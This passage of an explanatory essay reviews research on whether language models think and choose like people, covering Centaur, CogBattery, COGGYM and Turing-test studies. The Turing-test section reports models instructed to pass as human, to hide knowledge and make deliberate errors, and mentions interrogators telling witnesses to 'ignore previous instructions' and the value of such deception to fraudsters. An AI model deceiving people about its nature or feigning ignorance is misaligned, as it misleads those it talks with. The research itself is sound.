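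Centaur also did better on Psych-201 experiments that were not in its training, with an average gain of 0.28. The standard error was 0.10, so the true gain could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 0.5. Even the low end is comparable to the loss in human-likeness that post-training usually causes. Centaur's training is also a kind of post-training, but it rewards the model for predicting what people chose. Models seem to become less human-like because of what developers reward, and a developer who wanted to reverse this could change what is rewarded.

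Several critics doubt that Centaur has learned much about how people think. They found that it keeps most of its accuracy when the instructions are missing, or when it is given only a list of the person's past choices. Someone who has pressed the left button nine times will probably press it again, and a model can predict this without information about what the buttons do.

In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) tested this objection on smaller models they had trained on the same data. When they replaced what people saw and the feedback they received with blank placeholders, but kept the sequence of choices, the models lost about 76 per cent of what they had learned and did worse than chance. Shuffling the trials made no difference where trials were independent, but reduced accuracy where each trial depended on earlier responses. The models were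 evidently using the content of the experiments, at least at these smaller sizes.

Oh and Gobet found a more serious limit in how well this training carries over to new experiments. On experiments of the kind they had trained on, a model less than a hundredth the size of Centaur could match it, and all fourteen of their models beat the best model without such training. But on 18 experiments from Psych-201 that none of them had been trained on, only three of the fourteen beat the best model without such training. This was a demanding comparison, because that model was as large as the largest of the fourteen and many times larger than most. Still, the result suggests that much of what these models learn is how people behave in particular kinds of experiment. This limit could matter to a company that wanted to predict reactions to a new product, because nobody would have recorded any choices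 about it yet.

Oh and Gobet see such models as a way to estimate how much of people's behaviour can be predicted, so that psychologists can judge how much their own theories could improve. They don't regard the models as theories of the mind, because the models don't explain how people make choices.

### Whether larger models are closer to people

Psych-201 compares models before and after post-training. Other studies have compared finished models of different sizes, and their results seem to conflict.

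Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, found that larger models understand words more as people do. They asked 20 people and five models to rate 766 Chinese nouns and verbs on ten dimensions, such as how strongly a word relates to movement, time, emotion or living things. They ranked the models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, by outside estimates of size, since OpenAI doesn't publish the real figures. The higher a model ranked, the more closely its ratings matched people's on every dimension except emotion and living things.

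The trend depends heavily on GPT-3.5, which clearly behaved less like people than the other four models did. Five models are also too few to separate the effect of size from the effects of everything else that changed between them. The flat result for emotion could mean that GPT-3.5 was already good at it, which left little room for improvement.

A second part of the study makes that less likely. Hong and colleagues recorded the brain activity of a storyteller and of 22 people who listened to her stories, and used the word ratings to predict how the listeners' activity followed the storyteller's. Overall, the models' ratings predicted this about as well as people's did. But the two sets of predictions overlapped least when they were based on ratings of emotion, and larger models did no better. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn what emotional words mean partly from their bodies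 and from each other, and that text conveys this only in part.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *COGGYM*, reached a similar conclusion about size from much broader evidence. They ran 50 models, including closed ones such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, through 258 experiments on common sense. The models had to judge, for example, who is to blame for an accident or where a falling object will land. Larger and newer models came closer to people's average judgements. Among the open models, size explained most of the improvement, and a newer model of the same size generally did no better.

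The best model accounted for 59 per cent of the variation in people's judgements on text experiments and 43 per cent on video. The judgements of one half of the human participants accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variation in the other half's. The measure is a squared correlation, so a model that assigned 20 points more blame than people did in every case would still get a perfect score.

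*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results. It tested 54 open models on text versions of 13 classic psychological tasks and compared their errors with people's. On seven of the tasks, more than 70 per cent of the models fell outside the range where most people score (within one standard deviation of the human average). Larger models were not consistently closer to human scores.

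Many models showed the same weakness as people on the Stroop task, but to a much greater degree. In this task, a person sees a colour word such as "red" printed in blue and has to name the colour of the ink. The mismatch lowers people's accuracy from about 98 to 93 per cent. In the text version, which gives the colour as a label beside the word, the mismatch lowered the models' accuracy from 93 to 56 per cent. The models would have seemed human-like in a study that tested only whether the effect occurred.

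In another task, letters appear one at a time and the participant says whether each matches the letter two places back. Like people, the models were more likely to be fooled by near misses than by ordinary letters. But they also reported a match for 33 per cent of the ordinary letters, while people did so for 7 per cent. People make this mistake when they lose track of the sequence. The models' input included all the earlier letters, so their errors must have had a different cause.

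The models' judgements of their own answers also differed from people's. On a set of general-knowledge questions, they were right less often than people (66 per cent against 72) but more confident (86 per cent against 79). In a task where they could bet one or two sweets on each answer, 37 of the 54 models always made the same bet. Gemma 3 27B always bet one sweet, though it was right 87 per cent of the time. When Hou and colleagues repeated the test with the bets labelled A and B, most models chose the same letter whichever bet it stood for. The probabilities that models gave to their answers were a much better guide to whether the answers were right than the confidence the models stated.

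Larger models aren't consistently closer to people, partly because getting better at a task makes a model more like people only until it is as good as they are. One task tells participants to press a button for one colour and hold back for another. People press when they shouldn't 21 per cent of the time. The 54 models averaged 25 per cent, but none of the nine largest ever made the mistake. On the Stroop task, where most models were far worse than people, the largest ones had moved most of the way towards the human level.

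Wu and colleagues dispute the claim that models differ from people because the models perform too well. Only 11 of their experiments reported how often people were right. In those, people averaged 79 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 73 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The better Gemini did relative to people, the closer its judgements were to theirs. But Wu and colleagues chose experiments in which people do nearly as well as possible, and when people are mostly right, a model that gets more answers right will agree with them more. Binz and colleagues found some of their largest losses in reasoning experiments, where people often go wrong, so the two findings can both be correct.

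Nobody gave CogBattery's text versions to people, so some of the differences between models and people may come from the change of format and the lack of time pressure. Each model also answered each question only once, so the study can't show how much its answers would have varied. Wu and colleagues asked repeatedly and found that the answers hardly varied. They got a better match with people when they asked each model to state what share of people would choose each option. So a model can predict some of the variation among people even when its own answers hardly vary.

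### Passing as a person

Some language models already resemble people by the standard of Turing's test. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had 284 people take part in a version of the test. An interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person in 73 per cent of its games and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 56 per cent.

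GPT-4.5 and Llama were both told to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. When told only to convince the interrogator that they were human, GPT-4.5 won 36 per cent of games and Llama 38 per cent. GPT-4o, which also played without a character, won 21 per cent, slightly less than ELIZA, a scripted program from 1966. Jones and Bergen chose the character after trying five sets of instructions on seven models, so whoever wrote it deserves some of the credit for the models passing. *Who are you?* (2026) makes the same point about an earlier test, in which interrogators took GPT-4 for a person in 49.7 per cent of games even with its best instructions, compared with 66 per cent for real people.

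A perfect imitation of a person would win half its games, because the interrogator could only guess. GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent, so there must have been some difference between it and the people it played against. Interrogators noticed the difference but took it as a sign that GPT-4.5 was the human. GPT-4.5 therefore matched their idea of a person better than real people did.

The interrogators' methods help explain this. In 61 per cent of games they made small talk, and they most often justified their verdicts by how the witness wrote. They did better when they said something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. Ignorance was also a fairly reliable sign of a person. One interrogator chose correctly because the witness didn't know something "that any AI should know". To pass as a person, a language model has to hide most of what it knows, as Turing's machine did by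 getting sums wrong on purpose.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, repeated the experiment in Finnish. They expected the model to fail, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs a great deal from the written language. They gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that the human players received and had it write its own instructions for its character. In May 2026, each of 36 people questioned a person and the model for as long as they liked. Seventeen identified the person correctly, 16 chose the model and 3 were undecided.

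Thirty-six games are too few to tell whether the judges were guessing or would be right about twice as often as wrong over a longer series. Their reasons are more informative. When they relied on language, they were wrong much more often than right, typically because they took slang and sloppy punctuation as signs of a person. They did somewhat better when they asked about personal experiences or tested for known weaknesses of language models.

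Models have done less well in other tests. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes group conversations among 17 people and 19 models, in which everyone also acted as a judge. Players sometimes mistook models for people, but the human players left recognisable traces. In an earlier Finnish study that Segersven and Henttonen cite, a model used rock climbers' slang fluently and knew the facts of the sport but couldn't talk convincingly about fear.

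### Sounding like a person and deciding like one

GPT-4.5 passed for a person roughly twice as often when it was told to play a character, but telling a model about a real person made almost no difference to how well it predicted what that person would do. The comparison is loose because the models and instructions differed. Still, slang and a few typing errors can be enough to change how a model sounds, while predicting someone's choices requires knowing which mistakes they will make and how often.

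Post-training also seems to affect the two abilities differently. It teaches a model to follow instructions, such as an instruction to behave like a shy twenty-year-old, so it probably helps with the Turing test. On Psych-201, it makes models slightly less human-like, including the Llama 3 models. A larger model from the same family passed as human in Jones and Bergen's Turing test.

A five-minute chat is also a poor way to find out how anyone makes decisions. The typical game in Jones and Bergen's study lasted eight messages, too few to show whether a witness takes more risks after a loss, or gives up a larger reward next month for a smaller one today. A machine could therefore pass even if it reasoned quite unlike a person about money, blame or danger.

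Jones and Bergen describe the Turing test as a measure of substitutability, meaning whether a machine can take a person's place in a conversation without the other party noticing. This matters to fraudsters, and in jobs where customers want to believe they are dealing with a person. Most employers don't need to hide that a machine does the work, so the Turing Trap, Brynjolfsson's warning about machines built to imitate people, doesn't depend on whether a machine can pass the test.

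Market research is one of the few jobs that a machine can take over only if it makes decisions the way people do. Suppose a small price rise would annoy 30 per cent of a firm's customers enough to cancel their subscriptions. A model that correctly concludes that the service is still worth the money might predict that only 5 per cent would cancel, and the firm would lose six times as many customers as it had planned for.
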